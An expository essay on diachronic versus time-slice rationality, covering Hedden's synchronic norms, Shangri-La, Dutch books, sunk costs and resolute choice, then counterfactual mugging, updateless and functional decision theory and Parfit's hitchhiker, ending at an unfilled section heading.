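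*Reflection*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, concerns beliefs that a person expects to have later:

P₀(*H* | P₁(*H*) = *n*) = *n*

If you know that you'll be optimistic about your health once you open an envelope of test results, you should be optimistic already. But if you expect to get drunk tonight and overrate your driving, you shouldn't adopt that opinion now. And you shouldn't be unsure what you're eating for breakfast just because you'll be unsure in ten years. Several philosophers therefore add an exception to the rule that you should already hold the opinions you expect to hold later. The rule doesn't apply when you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence.

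Hedden accepts the amended rule but thinks it is too narrow, because people should also defer to a weather forecaster who knows more than they do, and to their past selves about what they ate for breakfast long ago. Reflection is already synchronic, since it concerns what someone now expects to believe, but it conflicts with Impartiality because it gives that person's own future opinions a special status.

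### Two roads to Shangri-La

Hedden's clearest case against Conditionalization comes from Frank Arntzenius. A traveller is going to Shangri-La, and the guardians there toss a fair coin to choose her route. She goes by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by the mountains she keeps her memories, but if she goes by the sea, then at the city gate the guardians replace her memory of the journey with one of the mountain road. She knows all this before she sets out. The coin lands heads, so she goes by the mountains.

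1. Before the toss, her probability for heads is 1/2.
2. On the road she sees mountains, which she could see only after heads. Her probability rises to 1.
3. At the gate she learns nothing new about the coin, so by Conditionalization her probability stays at 1.
4. A synchronic rule starts instead from her present evidence, *M*, which is that she seems to remember mountains. She would have this evidence whichever way the coin fell, so P(*M* | heads) = P(*M* | tails) = 1.
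5. Her probability for heads should therefore be (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

If the coin had landed tails, she would have been certain of tails on the sea road. If she then learned nothing new at the gate, Conditionalization would require her to stay certain of tails even though she seemed to remember mountains. But if the guardians replace her memories thoroughly enough, she ends up in the same decision state after either journey, and one state can't contain both certainty of heads and certainty of tails. So no policy for forming beliefs from her present state can satisfy Conditionalization on both roads.

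The difference could cost her money. Suppose someone in the city offers her a bet that wins £10 if the coin landed heads and loses £30 if it landed tails. If her probability for heads is 1, she should take the bet. If it is 1/2, she should refuse, because her expected loss is £10. After the mountain journey she would win. But if she takes the bet in this state, she would also have taken it after a sea journey, so a policy of accepting is worth −£10 before the toss. If the aim is advice that she can follow in the city, 1/2 is the better answer.

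Nobody disputes the traveller's identity, since the same woman arrives by either road. A supporter of the history view can therefore also answer 1/2. Answering 1 requires the further premise that her earlier certainty still binds her when she can no longer tell whether she ever had it.

Followers of Williamson might reach credence 1 in heads without any diachronic rule. If the traveller still knows she saw mountains, and knowledge is evidence, then her present evidence rules out tails. Hedden thinks she loses this knowledge at the gate, because she could easily have held the same belief falsely, but he admits he can't establish this decisively. If he is wrong, the case doesn't distinguish diachronic rules from synchronic ones, and the disagreement is about what counts as present evidence.

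### Losing money for certain

The main argument for Conditionalization is that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, known as a Dutch book. The following example is adapted from Hedden. Let *E* be "the forecaster predicts rain" and *H* be "it rains". A woman gives *E* a probability of 0.5 and *H* given *E* a probability of 0.75, but if she hears a forecast of rain, she will give *H* only 0.65. A bookmaker offers her two bets now and another if the forecast is for rain, adding a penny each time to make the offer attractive.

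| Result in dollars, leaving out the pennies | No forecast of rain | Forecast of rain, and it rains | Forecast of rain, and it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, now | 0 | +25 | −75 |
| Bet 2, now | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Bet 3, after a forecast of rain | Not offered | −35 | +65 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Every bet is exactly fair by the probabilities she has when she receives the offer, so the penny is enough to make her accept. She loses $5 whatever happens.

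Hedden compares a woman's earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two strangers can end up badly off in this way without either being irrational. Anyone who argues that two stages of one woman can't is assuming that the stages stand in a special rational relationship. Hedden denies that they do, so the argument begs the question against him.

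That seems right but incomplete, because the woman may be able to avoid the loss. By her present probabilities, accepting Bet 3 after a forecast of rain would lose her $10 on average. If the bookmaker will offer it only to someone who took the first two bets, she can foresee the loss and turn those down. If he'll offer it anyway, refusing the first two won't protect her, and she needs some way to stop herself from accepting Bet 3.

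### Hedden's replacements

Hedden still has to explain what is wrong with Frank, and he does so with *Uniqueness*, the claim that any body of total evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. Frank's evidence doesn't change during the day, so at most one of his opinions can be the right response to it. Hedden proposes replacing Conditionalization with *Synchronic Conditionalization*, which says that someone whose total evidence is now *E* should give each claim *H* the probability P(*H* | *E*), where P is the uniquely rational set of probabilities to start from, before any evidence.

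If a person's evidence only grows, from *E*₁ to *E*₁ and *E*₂ together, this rule changes her probabilities exactly as Conditionalization would. The two rules differ when she loses evidence, as at the gate of Shangri-La, because under this rule her probabilities no longer depend on the evidence she lost.

Hedden replaces Reflection with *Expert Deference*. He defines an expert as someone who has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. Given that an expert assigns *H* a probability of *n*, you should assign it *n* as well, whether the expert is your future self or a stranger. Hedden shows that the principle follows from the probability axioms if you and the expert start from the same probabilities, you know what the expert's starting probabilities are, and the expert's possible bodies of evidence are mutually exclusive. These are strong assumptions, but he points out that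 the amended Reflection rule needs parallel ones.

Uniqueness is the hardest part of Hedden's view to defend, because many philosophers think that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one opinion. Hedden answers that anyone who thinks this has to regard her own starting point as a historical accident. Where simplicity and explanatory power favour different hypotheses and nothing settles how to weigh the two, he suggests using the whole range of permissible probabilities instead of picking one.

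He also mentions that a rule could avoid Uniqueness by forbidding people, at each moment, to be disposed to abandon their current probabilities for no reason. Someone who changed her mind on a whim might still comply, since people don't always act as they are disposed to. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* (2025), Sophie Horowitz asks what a synchronic version of Conditionalization would be, since philosophers variously call it a plan, a policy or a disposition. She argues that conditionalizing looks bad by the standards people naturally use for plans, although being disposed to conditionalize is good. If so, a defender of the state view can't treat a plan to conditionalize and a disposition to do so as interchangeable.

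### Reasoning takes time

Even if present evidence settles what someone should believe at each moment, there may be further rules about what she does over a period. Abelard Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At each instant the arrow merely occupies a space, so Zeno concluded that it never moves. But motion takes an interval of time, and so does disobeying a policeman who shouts "Don't move!" Podgorski thinks some irrationality also takes an interval of time.

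The rules he has in mind apply to processes, such as reasoning, in which one mental state causes another. They avoid Hedden's argument from identity, because Lefty's reasoning can be good or bad whether or not she is Pre. They also explain why psychological continuity matters, since it consists of causal links between mental states. Conditionalization concerns only the sequence of a person's probabilities, so she could satisfy it even if a series of lightning strikes happened to change her probabilities in the right way.

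In one of Podgorski's examples, his friend Minnie is a habitual liar who keeps any promise she makes on the thirteenth of the month because she fears a curse. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to his party. He starts to form a belief about whether she'll come, which takes a moment, and he forgets the date at the instant the belief is complete. His evidence at that instant suggests that she'll stay away. Podgorski thinks he should still form the belief that she'll come, because he hasn't had time to respond to the loss. The example shows that belief can lag behind evidence, but it is only weak evidence against the state view. The date was part of his state when he began, so a policy that used only that state would have started him towards the same belief.

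In Podgorski's other example, two agents reach the same state through different histories. In one world, a woman, A, receives some evidence and reasons her way to a conclusion. In another, B1 receives the same evidence and starts the same reasoning, but lightning makes her forget it halfway through. Elsewhere in that world, lightning puts B2 into the state A was in at the halfway point, and B2 completes the reasoning. B1's first half and B2's second half together match A's whole sequence of states. Yet only A formed a belief in response to her evidence, and Podgorski concludes that the rationality of forming it isn't reducible to the rationality of the individual moments in the process.

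A and B2 do differ, but only in their pasts. At the halfway point neither could tell which of them she was, and both should go on to the same conclusion. Podgorski's rule can be a correct way to judge what they did even if it is no basis for advising them differently about what to do next.

In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) replies that Podgorski's cases are unconvincing, but he allows that there may be rules for reasoning. On his account, these would derive from synchronic rules, which apply to an agent's attitudes at a single time. A pattern of reasoning would be rational only to the extent that it tends to help people satisfy the synchronic rules better. Hedden could then criticise a belief caused by a lightning strike without treating the past as a basic source of requirements.

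Podgorski has another objection that is harder to answer. Frank violates Uniqueness only if his opinions change while his evidence stays the same. If evidence includes a person's beliefs, Frank's evidence changes whenever he changes his mind. If it includes only his current experience, it is too limited to support much physics. Hedden deliberately doesn't say what evidence is, but he needs an intermediate account before he can fault Frank.

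A referee gave Hedden a more troubling case, in which a racist bias makes a man forget all the evidence against a belief he would like to hold, and then the bias disappears. Hedden accepts that the man's belief may now be rational, because it fits the evidence he has left, but adds that it may still fall short of knowledge. People who find this hard to accept are probably judging how the man came to hold the belief, which even he may no longer be able to tell from his present state.

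### Lucky guesses and changes of heart

Hedden developed the view further in a book, *Reasons without Persons*, the subject of a 2017 symposium in *Analysis*. In *Reasons without Humans*, James Lenman (2017) objects that Expert Deference has no practical use because nobody has ever met an expert in Hedden's sense. He finds Synchronic Conditionalization "a little empty", since it amounts to telling people to believe what their evidence supports.

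Lenman also imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and decisions at random. By luck, they are always exactly what Hedden's principles require. If rationality is only about getting the right answer at each moment, she is perfectly rational, but Lenman thinks she plainly isn't.

Hedden can answer by separating what a person's evidence supports from whether she holds her belief on the right basis. In *Time-Slice Rationality* he discusses someone who wakes from a blow to the head with exactly the right probabilities, and suggests that the basis of a belief may depend on present dispositions, such as what she would believe if her evidence were different. Professor Lucky has no reliable dispositions of this kind, so Hedden can fault her for her present state. But this answer doesn't distinguish A from B2, because they have the same dispositions at the halfway point.

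Other critics focus on plans rather than beliefs. Justin Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one diachronic norm, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. Suppose a man decides in January to spend August in Italy but never books anything. He didn't have to book on any particular day, so it's hard to say when he went wrong. Snedegar also considers how a synchronic theory might handle such cases. One possibility is a rule that applies to a person who now has an unfinished plan and little time left. Under this rule, the man would be at fault by July, but not in March.

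A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the problem with a student, Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist. She'll never finish a degree at this rate. But each day's choice of subject fits her wish to graduate, so Hedden seems unable to call her irrational on any day. The reviewer suggests that Hedden could accept this result, since Carrie may lack decisiveness rather than rationality.

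Hedden's book contains a stronger response. Lenman reports that it extends Uniqueness to preferences between complete possible worlds, so that rationality settles how a person should rank them. Carrie would then rank some of them wrongly on most days, unless her options were equally good. But Hedden says in *Time-Slice Rationality* that reason doesn't dictate a preference for chocolate over vanilla. Lenman objects that nobody has preferences between complete worlds, and that Hedden argues for the extension far too quickly. It is easier to accept that Carrie may be rational than to defend this extension.

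### Money already spent

Choices can seem to depend on the past even when the person choosing hasn't forgotten anything or changed their mind. Omar has spent £100 repairing an old canoe. Finishing the job will cost another £50, and he can then sell the canoe for £40. If he stops now, he gets nothing for the canoe. Economists call the £100 a *sunk cost* because he can't recover it whatever he does.

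| | Finish | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Money from now on | 40 − 50 = −10 | 0 |
| Money overall, including the first £100 | −110 | −100 |
| Value from now on, if redeeming the £100 is worth £15 to him | −10 + 15 = +5 | 0 |

Counting the £100 already spent lowers the totals for finishing and stopping by the same amount, so stopping is still better by £10. Someone who cares only about money makes a mistake if he finishes because he has already spent so much.

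The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that people may reasonably care whether their earlier efforts were in vain, and that a later act can affect this even though it can't change what happened. If Omar abandons the canoe, his weekends in the shed will have been wasted. Finishing it would redeem them, and if he values that at more than £10, finishing is the better choice.

We can add this value to Omar's decision state, as we did with the winner of the mother's coin toss. Let *u* be 1 if he has an earlier investment that he could still redeem, and 0 if he doesn't. Finishing is then worth −10 + 15*u*, and Omar can maximise expected value without considering any more of his history. A stranger who found the half-repaired canoe would have *u* = 0 and ought to leave it alone. Here too, *u* can record either what Omar remembers spending or what he actually spent, but only the memory is part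 of his present mental state.

A person can redeem an investment that someone else made. If Omar dies, his daughter might finish the canoe so that his work isn't wasted. The past matters here because she values completing that particular piece of work.

The same value can also lead Omar to overspend. Suppose he pays the £50 and then finds that the canoe needs another £50 of work. By the same calculation, carrying on is again worth £5. If this happens twice more, he will have spent £300 on a canoe worth £40, even though each payment looked sensible when he made it. He needs to include the chance of more unexpected work in his calculation, and to check that he really would pay more than £10 for redemption each time.

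Ryan Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers an explanation of why people care about consistency over time. A game-show contestant slightly prefers a beach holiday to a skiing one, so she puts a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday. She then changes her mind for no reason, takes the skiing holiday and loses the voucher. For another contestant, a die roll she hasn't seen determines which box holds the holiday she prefers. She puts her voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of holding it, but everyone then sees that the roll went against her, so she takes the other box. Both contestants lose $50, but only the first seems foolish.

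Doody thinks this is because the first contestant could have hidden her mistake by taking the beach holiday, while the second had nothing to gain by pretending. Doody suggests that people have a standing desire to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves, and that they feel pressure to honour sunk costs when doing so would help them tell a story in which they never made a losing bet. The evidence is mainly people's intuitions about such examples, so other explanations are possible. But if Doody is right, Omar's concern for his past is a present desire, and he can choose by a rule that depends only on his present beliefs and desires.

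### Keeping to a plan

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen defended *resolute* choice, which gives earlier decisions a stronger role. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if another act would later look better to someone who ignored the plan. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she'll want later and considers only plans she expects to follow.

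An example adapted from David Hume shows the difference. Rosa's corn is ripe today and her neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. A day's help with the harvest is worth £30 to the recipient and costs the helper £10. The neighbour will help Rosa only if he thinks she'll help him in return, and he is an excellent judge of character. He is about to emigrate, so she has no reputation with him to protect.

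If Rosa is sophisticated, she and the neighbour both foresee that she'll stay at home tomorrow, so neither helps the other. If she is resolute, he helps her today, she helps him tomorrow, and she gains £30 − £10 = £20.

The standard objection is that Rosa has no reason to get up early tomorrow to help her neighbour. Her own harvest is safely in, and helping will cost her £10 and bring her nothing. Getting her neighbour's help was a good reason to adopt the plan, but the plan has now served that purpose. A critic can hold this view and still agree that people who keep to such plans do better.

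McClennen thinks that Rosa should judge whole courses of action, because by her own standards she does better as someone who can carry out her plans. That is a good argument for becoming resolute if she can, but a weaker one for helping after the benefit has arrived, since staying at home would not undo it. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) addresses this gap. It accepts that being an agent who plans has practical benefits, but argues that these don't fully explain why the norms of planning have force in a particular case. It completes the explanation by appealing to self-governance, both at a time and over time, which supports a modest presumption in favour of keeping to one's plans. If Rosa cares about governing her own life in this way, helping tomorrow achieves something that staying at home doesn't.

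According to Lenman, Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is useful but not rationally required. In *Against dynamic consistency*, Anthony DiGiovanni draws on Hedden to reject the demand that a person's later choices match her earlier plans. He is sceptical of updateless choice for the same reason.

Whether resolute choice supports the history view depends on what Rosa has to be faithful to. Doody contrasts a norm of following through on the plans you made yesterday with a norm of following through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday. Only the first is diachronic. If Rosa remembers her plan correctly, both norms require the same action, and following the second is enough to earn her the £20. If she forgets her plan overnight and stays in bed, she breaks the diachronic norm, but she can't find that out by asking herself what she decided.

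## Should an agent pay for outcomes it has already seen did not happen?

Rosa's neighbour had already kept his side of their plan when her turn came. Some decision theorists go further and think an agent should sometimes pay for a benefit it never gets, if paying is part of the policy that looked best before the agent knew how things would turn out.

In a standard example, a predictor with an excellent record offers Dana a bet on a fair coin toss. On heads, it will give her $2, but only if it expects that she would have paid $1 on tails. On tails, it will ask her for the $1, and she can refuse. Dana agrees to play, and the coin lands tails.

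### What the bet is worth before and after the toss

If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying on tails is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 before the toss. A policy of refusing is worth nothing, because a refuser gets nothing on heads either. Once Dana has seen tails, paying leaves her $1 poorer than refusing would. The blog post *You’re Not One “You”* uses these stakes and presents the case as one of the cleanest ways to distinguish the main decision theories.

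Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If it is right with probability *q* about both payers and refusers, paying is worth *q* − 0.50 and refusing is worth 1 − *q*, so paying is better when *q* is above 0.75. A larger prize lowers that threshold. In the original version, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the payment is $100 and the prize is $10,000. Paying is worth $4,950 with a perfect predictor, and it remains the better policy if the predictor is right only a little more than half the time.

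Nesov's player also has no chance to plan, because she hears about the game only after the coin has landed. With some warning, she could sensibly have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. Without warning, a resolute chooser has no earlier decision to carry out, so if she pays, she is acting on a plan she would have made but didn't.

The advice to judge such an imaginary plan by earlier probabilities is incomplete until someone specifies how far back to go. In the discussion below *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader invents a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. Suppose a player has probability *p* of meeting the second predictor and 1 − *p* of meeting the first. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 0.33. A player who has met the first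 predictor can ignore the second if she sets aside only the result of the toss, but not if she goes back to what she believed before meeting either.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes updateless choice as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do, and adds that this makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Nesov's player had never thought about such predictors. She follows the advice of an earlier self who knew the rules but not the result, even though she was never in that position.

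### How the theories reach their verdicts

*Causal decision theory* values an act by what it would cause, while *evidential decision theory* values it by what the agent should expect, given that she does it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from Newcomb's problem, where the two theories disagree. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since people who do so usually find the million, while causal theory recommends taking both, since her choice cannot change what is in them.

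Under both theories, Dana should refuse to pay if the coin lands tails. Paying would cost her $1 and bring about nothing she wants. Her refusal is evidence that she would have won nothing on heads, but she already knows the coin landed tails.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells her to pay. As *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on a discussion site, explains, the theory looks for the policy that is best by the agent's prior beliefs. If *U* is utility, *o* is what the agent has observed, *a* is an act and π is a policy, the two rules are:

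- Evidential: choose the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *a*, *o*).
- Updateless: choose the policy π with the highest E(*U* | π), and do what it prescribes for *o*.

Under the first rule, Dana compares −$1 for paying with $0 for refusing. Under the second, she compares $0.50 with $0. She still takes account of having seen tails, because her policy prescribes different acts for heads and tails, but she doesn't use the result to revise the odds when she judges the policy.

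Dai's first version of the theory ignored observations but still chose one act at a time, so an agent following it could settle for a smaller payoff. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows an agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20. He also simulates what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that chooses one act at a time may say "$10" because it expects the simulated agent to say "$10", while one that chooses its answers to both results together will always say "$20".

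*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), also recommends paying. An agent who follows it considers each answer her decision procedure could give and asks how everything that depends on that procedure would turn out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts this with changing only the physical output of the agent's hardware and holding everything causally separate fixed. On the functional approach, when Dana imagines refusing, she also imagines that the predictor expected her to refuse.

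*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that an agent who refuses to pay must make two separate changes before she will pay. She must choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and she must stop conditioning on what she has observed. In the coin toss, paying comes out ahead only if Dana makes both changes. If she judges the rule "pay on tails" but takes it as known that the coin landed tails, the rule costs her $1. If she ignores the result but considers only the act, with the prediction held fixed, paying gives her an even chance of losing $1 for nothing.

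The theories disagree less about what to promise in advance. The table follows the account in *Updateless Decision Theory*, which assumes that the predictor works from a detailed scan of the agent.

| When Dana can bind herself or choose | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Commit to paying | Commit to paying | Commit to paying |
| After the scan, before she sees the coin | Refuse | Commit to paying | Commit to paying |
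| After she sees tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The causal theorist will commit to paying only before the scan, because afterward she can no longer influence the prediction. The evidential theorist will commit until she sees the coin, provided she takes her choice as evidence of what the predictor found. The set-up usually includes this assumption, but not always.

Updateless and functional theorists don't always pay. In a case from *Functional Decision Theory*, a householder has heard a rumour that her house has termites. A reliable predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. An evidential theorist who has received the letter expects a sound house if she pays and termites if she refuses, so she pays. But termites are just as common among people who pay as among people who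 refuse. Payers get the letter only when their houses are sound, and then lose $1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing.

A causal theorist may also be able to pay on tails if the predictor works by simulating her. Cooper and colleagues discuss this idea for Newcomb's problem. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the real chooser or the simulation should expect to gain ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more by taking one box than by taking both. Suppose, similarly, that when Dana's coin lands heads, the predictor simulates her seeing tails. Then when she seems to see tails, she can't be sure that the coin landed tails. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, paying has an expected value of $0.50, provided that a simulated Dana cares about the real Dana's money.

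Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of problems, causal decision theory permits the policy that was best beforehand if the agent has suitable beliefs about which instance of itself it is. Their general method requires other parts of the world to depend smoothly on the agent's policy, and they show that where the dependence jumps, no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always work. Dana can pay on this basis while still updating on everything she has seen, because the only change is in what she infers from seeing tails.

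### Alice, Bob and Clare

*You're Not One "You"* retells the bet with three people. Alice receives the offer. Bob will get $2 on heads if the predictor expects Clare to pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. Before the toss, Alice and Bob both want Clare to be someone who pays. But when the coin lands tails, Clare sees no reason to give up a dollar for a bet that was never going to benefit her.

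The post argues that Dana's case has the same structure. Dana before the toss corresponds to Alice, the Dana who would have seen heads to Bob, and the Dana who saw tails to Clare. They are so similar, and usually want such similar things, that people naturally think of them as one agent. If they are three agents, Dana's refusal is a failure to cooperate among agents with different aims, not a blunder. Alice might sensibly try to bind Clare in advance, and the post interprets a commitment before the toss in the same way.

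An updateless theorist treats what the post calls three agents as a single policy. On his account, "tails" is an input to that policy, and refusing to pay on tails reduces the policy's value from $0.50 to zero. Dana has therefore chosen badly by the odds she accepted when she agreed to play.

The post explains this apparent dispute about identity mainly by what each agent is trying to maximise. Clare counts only the future people she may become, all of whom have seen tails. Alice isn't Bob or Clare, yet she wants the payment, so an agent can value the bet without being the person who benefits from it.

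Caring about Bob wouldn't be enough to make Clare pay either, even if she loved him as much as herself. She knows that the coin landed tails, so he'll get nothing whatever she does. She has a reason to pay only if she still values what the bet was worth to him before the toss, as Alice does, and the post says that she would pay in that case.

### Do the payers really end up richer?

Defenders of functional decision theory often point out that its followers do better. If a thousand people each play Dana's game once, payers win about 50 cents on average and refusers win nothing. *You're Not One "You"* objects that this argument is circular. The average includes both people who saw heads and people who saw tails, which is how Alice assesses the bet, so it shows that her preferred policy does best from her standpoint but not that her standpoint is the right one.

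The same objection applies to a refuser who boasts that everyone who refused on tails kept a dollar, because she has assumed Clare's standpoint. The post admits this and finds no neutral way to decide which agent's standpoint should count.

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agents do better depends on whether we compare only agents who face the same choice or also count differences in the choices they face. Someone designing an agent would have reason to count both. But if she found that her agent was going to live among people who punish followers of functional decision theory, she should build something else. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues more generally that "a better decision theory" can be made precise in more than one way, and that which way we choose affects the verdict.

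Schwarz adds that a designer can get many of the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. A man who would rather suffer exposure than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Similarly, if Dana would rather lose a dollar than leave a bet unpaid, she would pay on tails even after updating. The predictor would foresee this, so she would have the same even chance of $2 as any agent who pays. As with Omar and his canoe, a present desire can lead an agent to act as loyalty to the past would. The new desire has a drawback, though, because refusing to pay would now make Dana worse off in a way it didn't before.

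A reader offers another defence in the discussion below *Counterfactual Mugging*. Suppose the predictor tells you that the coin landed heads, but that you won't get $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the reader argues that if you want to be that sort of person, you should pay when tails comes up. This explains why someone who hasn't seen the coin should want to be a payer, but not why she should still want to be one after seeing tails. McClennen's advice to Rosa has the same gap.

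### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

A commenter on *You're Not One "You"* answers the circularity charge with a case in which agents who pay end up richer whichever way the coin lands. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* restates the case before revising it. A perfect predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks her for $100 either way. The predictor then gives her $10,000 if it predicted that she would have paid after the *other* result.

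| Policy | Total if heads | Total if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse after either result | $0 | $0 |

The first policy beats the last by $9,900 on heads and by $9,900 on tails, so we can rank them without averaging over the two results. Clare's standpoint therefore gives the same ranking of these two policies as Alice's. But the table also shows why the case is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Once the agent has seen one result, and if what she would have done on the other is held fixed, refusing always leaves her $100 better off. A causal theorist who updates will therefore refuse whichever result she sees, and receive nothing.

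An evidential theorist may pay without caring what happens in the other branch. If she thinks she would probably have decided the same way after the other result, paying is good evidence that her $10,000 is coming. Paying is worth the $100 if it raises the probability of the prize by just one percentage point. Dana's case is quite different because paying on tails is not evidence of any money to come.

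Asking for $200 after tails but only $100 after heads would weaken this link. Someone who pays $100 might refuse to pay $200, so she can't assume that her answers would match. A policy of paying in either case still leaves her with $9,900 or $9,800. If she is unsure that her answers would match, she has more need to choose them together.

The refined version replaces the prize with a penalty. The predictor asks for $1 and does $1,000,000 of damage if it has predicted that the agent would have refused after the other coin result. It has already written down its prediction and sealed it in an envelope, which it will open in the actual world. An agent who refuses whatever the coin shows will therefore suffer actual damage, even if he doesn't care about the other result because it never happened.

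These cases refute the claim that payers look better off only on average, but they don't show that Dana should pay. In them, the person who has seen the coin receives the rewards and penalties, whereas Dana would have been rewarded for her policy only if she had seen heads. Someone could pay in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and refuse in Dana's coin toss without contradiction.

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* also raises a broader objection, quoting Scott Garrabrant's complaint that arguments for utility theory assume agents stop caring about possible worlds in which an observation went differently. Machina made a similar complaint using the example of the mother with one treat, but she valued fairness, whereas Dana wants only money. Before the toss, Dana maximises her expected winnings in the ordinary way. She departs from the ordinary theory only after seeing tails,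 when she does not recalculate as if heads no longer mattered.

### The hitchhiker's promise

Paying can also seem pointless when the agent has already received the benefit. In the decision problem called *Parfit's hitchhiker*, Hugo is dying in the desert with no money on him. A driver who is very good at reading people will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. He promises to pay, and she believes him. She has now driven him to a cash machine in the city, and he will never see her again after this.

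If we value Hugo's life at $1,000,000 and the driver never errs, a policy of paying was worth $999,000 in the desert, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Once he is in the city, paying only loses him $1,000. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, he should then refuse, although he should have bound himself beforehand to pay if he could. *You’re Not One “You”* accepts this verdict on the evidential theorist's behalf, describing such results as a "sad consequence of having imperfectly aligned agents".

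Unlike Dana, who got nothing, Hugo has benefited from his policy, because he is alive only because the driver expected him to pay. He has also made a promise. On the history view, he may owe the driver $1,000 in a way that a man who merely woke up with the same memories would not, just as Vera owes Tom a lift and Nell doesn't.

But the argument from prediction doesn't depend on the promise. If Hugo had said nothing and the driver had expected him to pay anyway, every figure would be the same. She would have left him there if he had promised but she had expected him to break his word. The promise may give him a moral reason to pay, but paying is the better policy because the driver predicts what he will do.

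Some defenders of functional decision theory argue that Hugo should pay purely out of self-interest, because refusing would contradict what he can see around him:

1. A perfect driver brings someone to the city only if he will pay.
2. So nobody both reaches the city with her and refuses.
3. When Hugo imagines refusing, he therefore can't hold fixed everything else he believes, including that he is in the city and that the driver is perfect.
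4. By the rules of the case, someone who would refuse is left in the desert.
5. So his real choice is between losing $1,000 and dying.

They extend the argument to imperfect drivers by dividing the problem into cases. Suppose the driver has a 95 per cent chance of reading Hugo correctly and otherwise tosses a coin to decide what to expect, so that she is right 97.5 per cent of the time. If she reads him correctly, paying gains him $999,000. If she tosses a coin, paying costs him $1,000 whenever she picks him up. By the odds in the desert, a policy of paying is better by 0.95 × $999,000 − 0.025 × $1,000 = $949,025.

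Hugo, however, is no longer in the desert. If he refuses to pay now, he will have shown that the driver was only guessing, and in that case refusing does him no harm. A defender of paying can answer that Hugo has no control over whether she was guessing, because that was settled before he reached the cash machine. But the rescue was settled by then too, so if he must treat her method as fixed because it is in the past, he needs another reason not to treat the rescue as fixed.

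Schwarz presses this objection with a blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face such a choice again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you *are* being blackmailed, and that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Hugo can likewise say that dying in the desert isn't one of his options.

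Schwarz also doubts that the theory can determine what would happen if Hugo refused, because Hugo has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to work out probabilities under such a supposition. The theory can also evaluate an act solely by situations in which nobody performs it. For example, it evaluates refusing to pay by the case in which Hugo dies in the desert and so never reaches a cash machine.

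In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory implied that he should not have children, he would probably never have been born. It therefore implies that he should have them, even though he already exists whatever he decides.

If the driver predicts perfectly, the first three steps of the argument for paying are sound. They show that Hugo can't refuse while all his other beliefs stay true, but not which of those beliefs he should drop when he imagines refusing. A causal theorist supposes that the driver made a mistake, and a functional theorist supposes that Hugo never reached the city. The rules of the case support the functional theorist if the question is what happens to people who refuse. If the question is what refusing would now cause,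 what Hugo can see around him supports the causal theorist.

However persuasive the argument is for Hugo, it doesn't apply to Dana. A fair coin lands tails as often for people who refuse to pay as for people who pay, so refusing is consistent with everything she has observed. To justify paying, she also has to claim that she should still judge her policy by the odds before the toss.

### Would someone else have seen heads?

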